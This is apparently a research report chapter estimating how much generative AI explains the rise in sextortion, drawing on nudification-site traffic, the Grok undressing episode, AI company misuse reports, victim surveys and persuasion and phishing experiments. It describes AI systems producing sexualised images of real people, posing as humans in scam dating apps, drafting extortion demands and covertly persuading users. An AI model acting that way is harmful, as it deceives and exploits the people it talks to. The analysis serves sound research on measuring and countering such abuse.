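Case records start with a victim, who often can't tell how the offender made an image or wrote a message. Researchers can also study the tools by estimating how many people use nudification services and reading what AI companies disclose about the customers they ban. These sources cover far more activity than police files do, but researchers can identify very little of it as sextortion because offenders make their threats elsewhere, usually on messaging apps that the AI company can't see.

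### How many people use nudification services

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), gives the broadest estimate. In March 2026, ISD found 181 websites where users could upload a photo of a real person to turn into a sexual image or video. The sites had an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Most offered a few free images and charged for more, sometimes as little as ten cents each. Users also don't need any skill, and Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, notes that such apps often need only one photo of the person's face.

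The 40.1 million figure doesn't measure the number of abusers, because ISD seems to have added up the visitors to each site, so someone who tried three sites would count three times. ISD also included face-swapping tools and general image editors with weak safeguards, and some of their users want something harmless. Indicator, a news site that tracks these services, reported in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that ten leading sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, while ISD's top ten received 161 million in three months, or about 54 million a month. ISD's wider definition probably explains much of this fivefold gap. But ISD looked only for websites that ordinary search engines list, so it missed private services and people who run image models on their own computers.

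Growth is hard to measure for similar reasons. ISD cites a 2023 investigation in which the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 services. ISD's own total is two-thirds higher but covers more than five times as many sites, so a wider search could have produced the increase without any growth in use. Indicator found that visits to the ten sites it studied rose by only 4% in the six months to October 2025.

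Estimates of revenue vary just as widely. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites one estimate of over $36 million for undressing apps and another of $117 million for apps in the Apple and Google stores that could remove clothes from photos. People had downloaded the second group more than 705 million times, so the revenue was about 17 cents per download. Many of those users probably paid nothing, and some may have wanted the apps for other kinds of editing. Some services take visitors' money or attention without producing anything. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes advertised services that appear not to deliver the promised images.

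None of these totals measures how many users are blackmailers, and a share too small to noticeably change the traffic figures could still matter. If one visitor in 10,000 intended blackmail, ISD's total would include about 4,000 such people a month, each able to make fakes of many targets.

### What people say they want the images for

ISD also analysed 109,972 posts about sexual fakes from more than 30 platforms. It describes the motives as sexual gratification, control, humiliation, revenge, praise from other users and, for some people who make fakes on request, money. Many requests were for fakes of someone the user knew. One user asked for pictures of a teacher because they wanted to endanger her job. ISD doesn't list blackmail as a motive, but blackmailers have little reason to announce their plans on a public forum, and ISD couldn't see into private groups.

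Ding and colleagues map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images. Drawing on more than a hundred sources, they identify 11 kinds, from training data and image models to search engines, app stores and payment companies. Their definition of this abuse includes sextortion for financial gain, but they map how people make, share, find and pay for the images and don't estimate how many people use them for threats.

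The map is still useful for interpreting other evidence because it helps explain why users can easily replace a service that closes. When Reddit banned a large face-swapping community in 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site. When a platform for sharing image models banned models depicting real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another platform. Researchers studying whether sextortion falls after a popular service closes would therefore also have to find out where its users went. Otherwise, a steady number of cases could mean either that the service had never mattered or that offenders had switched to another one.

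Ding and colleagues also know of no study that has traced nudification apps to the image models they run on. Even an exact count of the apps' users would not show which developer's model had made the abuse possible.

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, often directly beneath the originals. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

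The Center examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up its findings to the 4.6 million that Grok generated in that period. The 23,000 figure is 0.5% of the total, so it must be based on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Even so, the number was clearly in the tens of thousands or close to it.

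X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January. ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. ISD still found about 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying on X. According to Engadget, the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after the January restrictions.

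The episode is good evidence that a free, convenient tool can draw in people who would not otherwise have made a fake. Some of the users would have gone to a nudification site anyway, but probably not all. The episode is much weaker evidence about blackmail, because an offender can't gain much by threatening to publish a picture that is already public, and ISD saw humiliation and control as the main purposes of these requests. A blackmailer would prefer to make the image privately, for example in the Grok app, where outside researchers couldn't count it.

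### South Korea's Telegram cases and the surveys of victims

Two scandals on Telegram in South Korea show how much sextortion and AI-made sexual abuse can differ. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces the country's digital sexual violence since the 1990s using news coverage, legal documents and earlier research. In 2019, investigators and journalists exposed the "Nth rooms", a network of chat rooms whose members extorted vulnerable women into producing sexual images. This organised sextortion predated today's image generators. In 2024, news coverage focused on chat rooms where people created and shared AI-made sexual images of women and girls they knew, including classmates and teachers. Victims came from more than 500 schools.

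Cha and colleagues describe the recent period as one of "deepfake and peer humiliation". Some people in the 2024 rooms may also have blackmailed their victims, but the main pattern was making and sharing images without demanding anything. The count of 500 schools therefore describes image-based sexual abuse and can't be used to measure sextortion.

Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected by AI-made intimate images worldwide. The South Korean scandal alone involved far more schools, so the global count must either miss most cases or use a much stricter rule for including a school.

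Surveys miss some fakes because a victim can report one only if she knows about it. Cha and colleagues argue that new technology has made this kind of abuse harder for victims to notice. A girl whose classmates share a fake of her in a closed chat may never find out, whereas a blackmailer has to tell his victim about the image. Surveys should therefore miss more of the fakes made for amusement or humiliation than of those used for threats, and so overstate the proportion of fakes that involve blackmail.

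Thorn asked sextortion victims whether they had faced an AI-made fake. To learn how often fakes lead to sextortion, researchers would need to ask people depicted in fakes whether anyone who made or shared a fake of them also demanded something.

### Chatbots in romance scams

The main public evidence on chatbots comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as the receptionist of a dating service. The men then moved to a messaging app, where workers using ChatGPT and an automated system continued the flirtation and pressed them for larger and larger payments. Staff also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on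 each victim.

OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not verify this estimate, which rests mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Targeted advertising seems to have been important in finding victims. OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content did not appear to be the decisive factor in how well the scams and propaganda campaigns in the same report worked.

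OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar tasks in other scam networks, likely based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and messages to victims. Many financial sextortion offenders work in Nigeria, but OpenAI describes these cases as fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders repeatedly built AI into their existing methods instead of designing new ones. This looks more like substitution than addition, although a faster version of an old scam can still reach more people.

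Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest documented case. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, while Anthropic's model Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to about 94 per user. After using up an allowance, users had to buy credits to keep chatting.

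This is strong evidence that one operator can keep thousands of conversations going at once. But the studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters, for live video calls and other tasks that would reassure suspicious users. The case is weak evidence of how many people would answer an unexpected message from a stranger, since these users had joined a dating app to talk to someone. Anthropic did not publish how many of the app's users paid.

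Anthropic (2025) had already reported a smaller romance scam bot, which other scammers could use to write dating app messages. One operator can thus sell conversational help to many offenders, much as a nudification service sells images. In principle, a sextortion offender could buy the same help without knowing how to set up an AI system.

The clearest example of AI replacing a language skill comes from a surveillance operation that Anthropic linked to China. Someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to covertly approach people in Syria, writing to them in the local dialect and translating their replies as they came in. An offender could do the same to blackmail teenagers in a language he doesn't know, though offenders in the Danish police cases mostly used English.

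### Chatbots in threats and blackmail

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the case closest to sextortion in the scam reports. Another Cambodian network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and some of its members impersonated law enforcement and told people they had to pay fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to create false identities, forge documents and translate messages. The offenders used fear, but they had no intimate images and did not threaten to share any. OpenAI says the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, an estimate again based on the scammers' own messages.

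Anthropic's reports do describe blackmail, with stolen data as the leverage. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a criminal used Claude to break into computer systems, choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts based on victims' finances and write demands meant to exploit their fears. Anthropic's 2026 report describes other hackers who threatened to publish stolen data unless they were paid.

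In these cases, AI systems helped criminals write threats and decide how much to demand. It is less clear that sextortion offenders would gain as much. The hacker had financial records to analyse and a technical attack to carry out, while someone blackmailing a teenager may know only his name, his school and his friends' accounts. An AI system could still help tailor the threat to those details or keep up the pressure overnight. Neither company has shown that threats written with AI make people more likely to pay.

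### What the companies can't see

None of these examples is clearly a sextortion case, but that is only weak evidence that offenders aren't using chatbots. Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical of misuse. A lone offender who asks for help translating a few flirtatious messages wouldn't meet those criteria, and his requests may look innocent. Even in the huge dating-app operation, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

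Each company also sees only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third model to make profile pictures. A sextortion offender might use a chatbot to meet someone, an image service to make a fake and a messaging app to issue the threat. Each of the three companies might have too little information to recognise the crime.

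Models that offenders run on their own computers leave no record with any company. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable image models customised to reproduce real people's likenesses. Anthropic describes the same problem with text models. It banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model, so the ban didn't stop it.

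A ban shows that someone tried to misuse a company's product, and perhaps that the model complied, but not how much the model helped, because companies rarely have a comparison group without AI. Anthropic tries to assess this uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth, but its baseline is usually an investigator's judgement of what the offender could have done alone.

OpenAI said in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Scammers, unlike people checking a suspicious message, have reason to hide what they are doing, so the real ratio is probably lower. The ratio also doesn't measure harm, since it compares numbers of uses and one scammer can have many victims.

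Better detection can make misuse appear to grow, as with NCMEC's generative AI reports. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Other companies that adopt it may report more offenders even if the number of offenders stays the same.

Police could fill some of these gaps when they seize an offender's phone or computer. A device may hold the original photo, the fake, the AI conversations and the messages to the victim, and no single company has all of these. If investigators recorded in every sextortion case whether they found such material, they could estimate how often offenders use AI. The estimate would apply only to offenders the police catch, but it wouldn't depend on victims recognising AI or on companies detecting it.

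### Which predicted effects have appeared

| Predicted effect of AI | What the records show |
|---|---|
| One offender can talk to many more people | Seen on a large scale in romance fraud, but not documented in sextortion |
| Offenders need less language skill and can invent identities more easily | Seen in fraud and covert recruitment |
| People without editing skills can make sexual fakes | Seen on a very large scale, mainly in other image-based abuse |
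| Offenders can threaten people without first obtaining a real image | Seen in hotline accounts of sextortion, but tool records don't show how often |
| Threats become more effective | AI has helped write threats in data extortion, but nobody has shown that it made them work better |
| Payments become easier to collect | Not seen; the romance scammers still relied on bank transfers and digital wallets |
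| Offenders become harder to identify | Not tested by these records |

The records leave little doubt that by the winter of 2025–26, a blackmailer could easily make a fake image for less than a dollar. Yet in the Danish cases from those months, offenders still obtained images mainly by manipulating victims into sending them. Cost and skill probably don't explain this. Offenders may find that real images make people more likely to pay, or they may see no reason to change a method that already works. If the first explanation is right, better image generators could still change the crime by making fakes more convincing. If offenders are mostly acting out of habit, fakes could spread quickly once a few offenders show others that fakes make money.

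## Combining the records: how much of the rise AI explains

To say how much sextortion AI has caused, we need to know how many victims would have escaped it if generative AI didn't exist:

**cases added by AI = cases that happened − cases that would have happened without AI**

Nobody can observe the last term, and neither the rise in reports nor the number of cases with a fake image is a reliable substitute. Suppose a country has 100 cases a year before AI tools arrive and 150 a few years later, 40 of them involving an AI fake. Suppose offenders would have blackmailed 20 of those 40 people anyway, with a real picture coaxed from the victim or a bluff. Without AI there would have been 130 cases, so AI added 20. The rise of 50 overstates AI's effect because it includes 30 cases that would have happened anyway, and the count of 40 fakes overstates it because half of them replaced an older method.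 A count of fakes can also be too low because it leaves out cases that AI may have caused without a fake, such as when a chatbot kept a boy talking until he sent a real picture.

### Three estimates of how many cases involve a fake

The share of cases with a fake image can at least be measured, but the three main estimates vary widely. Thorn and NCMEC found 11% in case reports, Thorn later found 13% in a survey of young Americans, and Wolbers and colleagues found 41% in Australia.

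| | Case reports: 11% | US survey: 13% | Australian survey: 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Reports about minors that said how the offender got the image | 285 people aged 13–20, sextorted before 18 | 220 victims aged 16–18 |
| Period | August 2020 to August 2023 | Any time up to autumn 2024 | Any time up to mid-2024 |
| What counted | Any fake or inauthentic image, including someone else's photo | A deepfake nude made with AI | "Digitally manipulated" material |
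| Source of the judgement | Researchers reading the report | The victim | The victim |

Differences in wording account for much of the spread. The 11% from case reports includes photos of other people passed off as the victim, which require no software. The American survey listed those separately, at 23%, alongside AI fakes, at 13%. Victims could choose several answers, so between 23% and 36% had faced one or both. On roughly the same definition, the survey figure is therefore at least twice the one from case reports. The gap is similar for AI alone, because AI and ordinary editing together made up less than half of the 11%, or under 5.5%, compared with the survey's 13% for AI.

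Some of the remaining difference is probably due to timing, since the case reports end in August 2023. But the surveys also include older cases. About half the victims in the American survey were 18 to 20 and were describing their childhood, so a 20-year-old's experience at 14 would date from around 2018. The 13% is therefore based partly on years when AI fakes were rare, so the share among new cases was probably higher by 2024.

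Both surveys also count people, while hotlines count reports. About a third of the Australian victims had experienced sextortion more than once, and Wolbers and colleagues could not separate the incidents. Someone blackmailed three times, but only once with an edited picture, could answer yes when asked about manipulation. The share of incidents involving manipulation may therefore be lower than 41%.

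The populations differ too, because the case reports mostly concern boys blackmailed for money. But neither survey gives much reason to think that fakes are more common in financial sextortion. In the Australian survey, young men faced far more financial demands than young women, yet the share reporting manipulated material was 38% for men and 44% for women, a gap small enough to be chance. In the American survey, it was 14% for both sexes. Australian victims who had met the offender only online did report manipulated material more often than those who had met the offender in person (47% compared with 32%), which might suggest a link with financial sextortion.

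Only 7% of the Australian victims said they didn't know whether the material had been manipulated, but victims can know that a picture is fake without knowing whether AI made it. The 13% comes closest to measuring AI use, while the 41% is better read as a high estimate.

### From fake images to added victims

Applying the two survey figures to NCMEC's roughly 50,000 financial sextortion reports in 2025 can still give a rough sense of scale. If 13% of the reports involved an AI fake, that would be 6,500 reports, and if 41% did, 20,500. We then have to guess how many of those victims offenders would have blackmailed anyway. If half would have been, AI would have added between 3,250 and 10,250 cases.

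| Share of reports with an AI fake | Reports with a fake | Added if half would have happened anyway | Added if 90% would have happened anyway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13% | 6,500 | 3,250 | 650 |
| 41% | 20,500 | 10,250 | 2,050 |

This calculation is an illustration, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Each report represents one victim.
- Shares from American and Australian surveys, which cover every kind of sextortion over several years, also hold for financial sextortion reported from around the world in 2025.
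- Victims identified fakes correctly, and AI made all of them. For the 41%, the second part is almost certainly false.
- Half of the victims would have been extorted without AI. No study supports this number or any other.
- AI made no difference in cases without a fake image. This leaves out every offender who used a chatbot to translate, invent a character or win trust, and then obtained a real picture.
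- Fakes had no knock-on effects. In reality, an offender who saves time on one victim may use it to approach another.

The number of people AI added could therefore fall outside these limits. It could be zero if every offender with a fake had an equally good alternative and chatbots made no difference, or above 20,500 if chatbots were decisive in many cases with real images.

Annual reports grew by about 39,000 between 2022 and 2025. If AI added no cases in 2022, the estimated 3,250 to 10,250 added cases would account for 8% to 26% of that growth. AI would be the main cause of the rise since 2022 only under fairly extreme assumptions about fakes, or if chatbots had a large hidden effect.

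### The timing argument

The simplest argument against AI as the main cause is that financial sextortion took off around the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. *Online Harms*, the alert archive of the Canadian hotline Cybertip.ca, shows a similar order. In October 2021, the hotline warned of an "alarming escalation" in sextortion tactics. Its alerts about AI deepfakes date from July 2024 and October 2026.

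Part of the early rise may have been better detection. Thorn and NCMEC note that companies' reports climbed sharply from the middle of 2022, and that NCMEC had warned the companies that June. But surveys, which don't depend on company reports, also point to a real increase. The Cyberbullying Research Center found that 5% of American middle and high school students had experienced sextortion in 2016 and 5.3% in 2019, compared with 15.4% of 13- to 17-year-olds in May 2025. Both the start of the financial wave and the spread of AI tools fall in the six years between the last two surveys, so these results can't separate their effects.

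The timing argument works well for 2021 and 2022 but less well for 2023, when reports more than doubled, because by then ChatGPT was popular and nudification services already drew millions of visitors a month. The case reports, which run to August 2023, are better evidence here than timing. Few of those that included the image's source involved AI or editing, so fabricated images can't account for much of the growth up to that August, though chatbots might have played some part that victims didn't notice.

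Even a perfect timing argument would show only that sextortion can surge without AI. AI could still have sustained a rise that began for other reasons. Perhaps, without AI, financial sextortion would have levelled off in 2024 as teenagers grew warier.

The later figures offer some evidence against a dramatic AI effect. Reports to NCMEC rose by about 16,000 in 2023, 9,000 in 2024 and 14,000 in 2025. At the pace reported by the Daily Sitka Sentinel, they would rise by another 10,000 to 19,000 in 2026. AI tools became far better and cheaper over these years, but the yearly increase in reports did not clearly grow. The evidence is weak because new reporting rules and encryption also affected the counts, in opposite directions.

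### Other causes of the rise

The spread of a profitable method among organised and semi-organised offenders is probably the best explanation for the early wave. Frontline describes "Hustle Kingdoms" in Nigeria, where young men live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a cut of their earnings. Others learn at university or from friends, as did the student who blackmailed the Canadian teenager with a real photo the boy had sent. The non-profit International Justice Mission has also traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. A method that people teach one another can spread quickly for years without new technology, because each successful offender may train several more.

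Easy payment channels are a less convincing cause of the rise. Thorn and NCMEC found that the two most common channels, gift cards and Cash App, became only slightly more dominant during the study. These channels make the crime possible on a large scale, but they were already widely available in 2020, so they can't by themselves explain why reports surged in 2022.

Changes to platforms fit the recent growth better. TikTok's decision to allow images in direct messages is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the 2025 growth, since it gave offenders a new way to obtain real images from very many teenagers. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because evidence such as the doubling of British hotline reports that year is consistent with either.

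Teenagers may also be sharing more intimate images. Florida Atlantic University's *Study Finds Teen 'Sexting' Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks* reports such an increase. The Australian survey allows a rough estimate of the effect. Its sextortion rates were 25.1% for those who had ever shared an intimate image, 6.1% for those who had not, and 11.3% overall, which implies that about 27% had shared one. If that share doubled and the two risks stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to about 16.5%. More sexting could therefore contribute substantially, but even a doubling would raise the rate far less than the tripling seen in the American surveys.

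These causes can also reinforce one another, in which case their separate contributions add up to more than the whole rise. Suppose there are 100 cases a year, then organised groups double the number of people approached and AI makes each approach 50% more likely to succeed. The total becomes 300. Without AI it would have been 200, so AI accounts for 100 of the 200 extra cases. The groups account for 150, because there would have been only 150 cases without them. Both figures are correct, even though they total 250. So even if AI explains some percentage of the rise, another cause may still explain most of it.

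### Whether AI matters more for recent growth

People who think AI is now driving sextortion can accept the findings for 2021 to 2023 and still argue that the crime has since changed. Their best evidence is the Canadian hotline's October 2026 warning that offenders increasingly skip getting a real image. According to Desai, teenagers said offenders had made fake images from photos posted on services including Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord.

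For growth, though, what matters is how quickly the use of fakes is increasing. Reports to NCMEC rose by about 14,000 between 2024 and 2025. The table keeps the assumption that half of the cases with fakes would have happened anyway, and varies the share of cases with a fake in each year:

| Share with a fake, 2024 | Share with a fake, 2025 | Cases added by AI, 2024 | Cases added by AI, 2025 | Part of the year's growth due to AI |
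|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13% | 13% | 2,340 | 3,250 | 7% |
| 5% | 13% | 900 | 3,250 | 17% |
| 13% | 41% | 2,340 | 10,250 | 57% |

The first two rows have the same share of fakes in 2025, but AI's part in that year's growth more than doubles from the first row to the second. A single survey, however accurate, therefore isn't enough to determine how much of the rise AI explains.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the Danish police files, in which offenders still mostly obtained real images, though Denmark could be unusual. AI probably explains more of the growth in 2026 than it did in 2023, but there is still no good evidence that it explains most of the growth.

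### Studies that could settle it

Hotlines could start by recording in every sextortion report whether AI seemed to be involved, and on what evidence. Thorn and NCMEC's study did part of this, but its main weakness was missing information. Only 31% of reports said how the offender got the image, and 11% of those involved a fake. So the share across all reports could be anything from about 3%, if none of the other reports involved a fake, to 72%, if all of them did. If 90% of reports had contained the information, the same 11% would have given a range of 10% to 20%. Better intake questions would therefore narrow the range more than a larger sample would.

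Forensic checks could show how often victims are right. Examiners with legal authority to handle the material would take a random sample of reported images and look for signs of AI generation or for the ordinary photo behind a fake, without knowing what the victim had said. Researchers could then correct the larger set of victims' answers with a standard formula:

**true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)**

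Suppose victims recognise 80% of AI fakes but also wrongly attribute 10% of other images to AI. A reported share of 13% would then mean a true share of only about 4%, while a reported 41% would mean about 44%. Small errors matter most when AI fakes are uncommon. The checks wouldn't cover bluffs, images the victim never saved, or the use of chatbots.

Repeated surveys with fixed wording would show whether total victimisation is rising, regardless of what companies choose to report. The Cyberbullying Research Center's three surveys come close to this design but are too far apart in time. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) belongs to an annual series that has recruited respondents in much the same way since 2019. Thorn surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025 and included additional questions on deepfake nudes and sextortion. It also had to screen out AI bots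 posing as respondents, a newer threat to surveys of this kind.

A sample of that size is too small to track AI's share from year to year. Each survey would need about 140 victims to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 26% of victims. If roughly 3% of respondents had experienced sextortion in the past year, as in Australia, that would mean surveying about 4,500 people. Detecting a rise from 13% to 18% would take more than 26,000. A cheaper approach is to track the sextortion rate among teenagers who have never shared an intimate image. That rate was 6.1% in the Australian survey, and fabricated images should push it up faster than the rate among those who have shared one. Bluffs could have the same effect, so the survey would also have to ask whether the victim saw a picture.

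None of these measurements would show what would have happened without AI. For that, researchers could compare places before and after one of them bans or blocks nudification services:

**effect of the ban = change where the ban applies − change elsewhere**

If reports rose from 1,000 to 1,150 in the place with the ban and from 1,000 to 1,300 in a similar place without one, the ban would have prevented about 150 reports. This holds only if both places would have followed the same trend without the ban. Sextortion offenders are often in a different country from their victims. A Canadian ban wouldn't stop someone in Lagos from using a service, so the comparison should be based on where offenders lose access rather than where victims live.

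When a service closes everywhere at once, researchers have no unaffected place to use as a comparison, but they could compare the number of threats made with fakes and with real images. If threats made with fakes fell and other threats rose by the same amount, offenders had switched methods. If other threats did not rise, the service had been adding victims.

A platform's closure would have to affect a large share of cases to be visible in annual totals. Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats, shut down in late 2023. Omegle and Wizz, an app for meeting other teenagers, had together appeared in about 10% of the CyberTipline reports that named the place of first contact. Even if all of those cases had disappeared, the drop would have been hard to see because the totals grew by a third the following year. Weekly counts from just before and after a closure would give researchers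 a better chance of finding an effect.

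## Experiments with people: whether AI conversation and fake images work better

AI companies' records show scammers using chatbots, but not how well those scammers would have done without them. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, because they decide who talks to an AI system and who talks to a person. No published experiment seems to have staged sextortion itself, but researchers have tested milder versions of its steps, such as winning a stranger's trust, getting someone to click a link or passing off a synthetic picture as real.

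### A week of texting with an AI system or a person

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, includes the experiment closest to the trust-building step. The researchers recruited adult volunteers, mainly from a university community, and told them the research was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day for seven days texting with each of two strangers. One stranger was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system pretending to be human. Both followed a general plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

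Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (ten people) installed the AI system's app and 18% (four) installed the human's. The volunteers also gave the AI system higher scores on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if they trusted both equally). They sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on app installations. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant, but every volunteer received both requests, so its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. In an exact test for paired answers, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI system's. The AI system also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred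 the productivity app.

The human partners also chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without the months of practice or the desperation of workers in scam compounds, so a real scammer might have done better. But the AI models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are more capable. Some volunteers suspected during the week that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all accepted its denials or excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI system, 20 of the 22 could say which.

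A week of friendly conversation is more like the slow grooming of a child for images than like financial sextortion, where the threat often comes within hours. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the experiment can't show how many people would answer a stranger. And agreeing to try out an app is a much smaller step than agreeing to send a nude picture.

The same study's interviews with 145 people from inside scam operations help explain why offenders might still prefer human labour. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. But nobody described an operation where AI handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper. They also said that managers handled the final, financial stage themselves because a mistake then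 could waste weeks of work. If sextortion groups are similarly cautious, they will automate the flirting before the threats.

### Persuading people to change their minds or give money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger opponents in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. AI shifted their ratings 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for them and could win up to £1,000.

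In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead fell to zero, though the debaters had by then received extra coaching. An AI system posing as a teenage girl would lose this advantage because it has to text like one. The casual texting in the romance-scam experiment also left little room for many facts, so AI probably succeeded there for another reason. Volunteers described it as positive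 and a good listener.

Even so, most blackmailers would be much more persuasive if they could match an elite debater. The effects fade, but that would matter little to a blackmailer who wants money the same night. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

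It is harder to say whether a system that is good at raising donations would also be good at extortion. The donors gave pennies from a bonus they had just received to a cause they could feel good about, and they could refuse without consequences. A boy facing blackmail pays to prevent something he dreads. His fear depends on the image and who might see it, and a blackmailer needs very little argument to explain that. The mass-email bluffs brought in over a million dollars with no conversation. Better arguments may therefore add less to a threat than to an appeal for charity, although an AI system could still help a blackmailer by answering the victim's objections or keeping him talking.

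Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert version shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

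This is partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. But even after the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. People in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to feel the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

A sextortion offender decides when to ask for a picture or make a threat, but he is limited first by how many targets answer him. Most persuasion experiments remove this limit by paying people to talk. In the formula for the number of people harmed, they therefore provide some evidence about the share who would send an image or comply, but none about the share who reply.

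### Phishing messages

Trials of phishing (tricking people into clicking a link or giving away information) come closer to testing first contact, because people can ignore the message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had written and tailored to them without human help. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for emails that AI wrote with some human editing, and 12% for control emails.

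Other trials also found that AI did about as well as people. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails sent within a large educational organisation, and found similar overall rates of opening, clicking and entering data. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged text messages written for them personally. They said they would click on 28.0% of the AI messages and 21.3% of the human ones. With so few people, the true difference could be anything from about 3 percentage points in favour of the human writers to 16 in favour of AI.

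In these results, how much AI helps depends on how well the attacker would do without it. An expert saves time but gets no more clicks. Someone whose own emails would do no better than the control emails could raise their click rate from 12% to 54%. Many financial sextortion offenders are probably in between, since they already use scripts that have worked for others.

The lure may also matter more than whether AI or a person wrote the message. In the text-message study, people said they would click on 38% of messages about jobs but 17% of those about their social media. That gap was much larger than the one between AI-written and human-written messages. Financial sextortion already had an effective lure before AI. Clicking a link is also quick and feels harmless, so a high click rate is weak evidence of how people respond to requests that make them hesitate.

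### Whether people can spot a synthetic picture

A fake nude's power over a victim depends partly on whether parents and classmates would believe it is real. Offenders can also use synthetic faces in the fake profiles with which they first approach victims. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites research in which people judged an earlier generation of AI faces more trustworthy than real ones.

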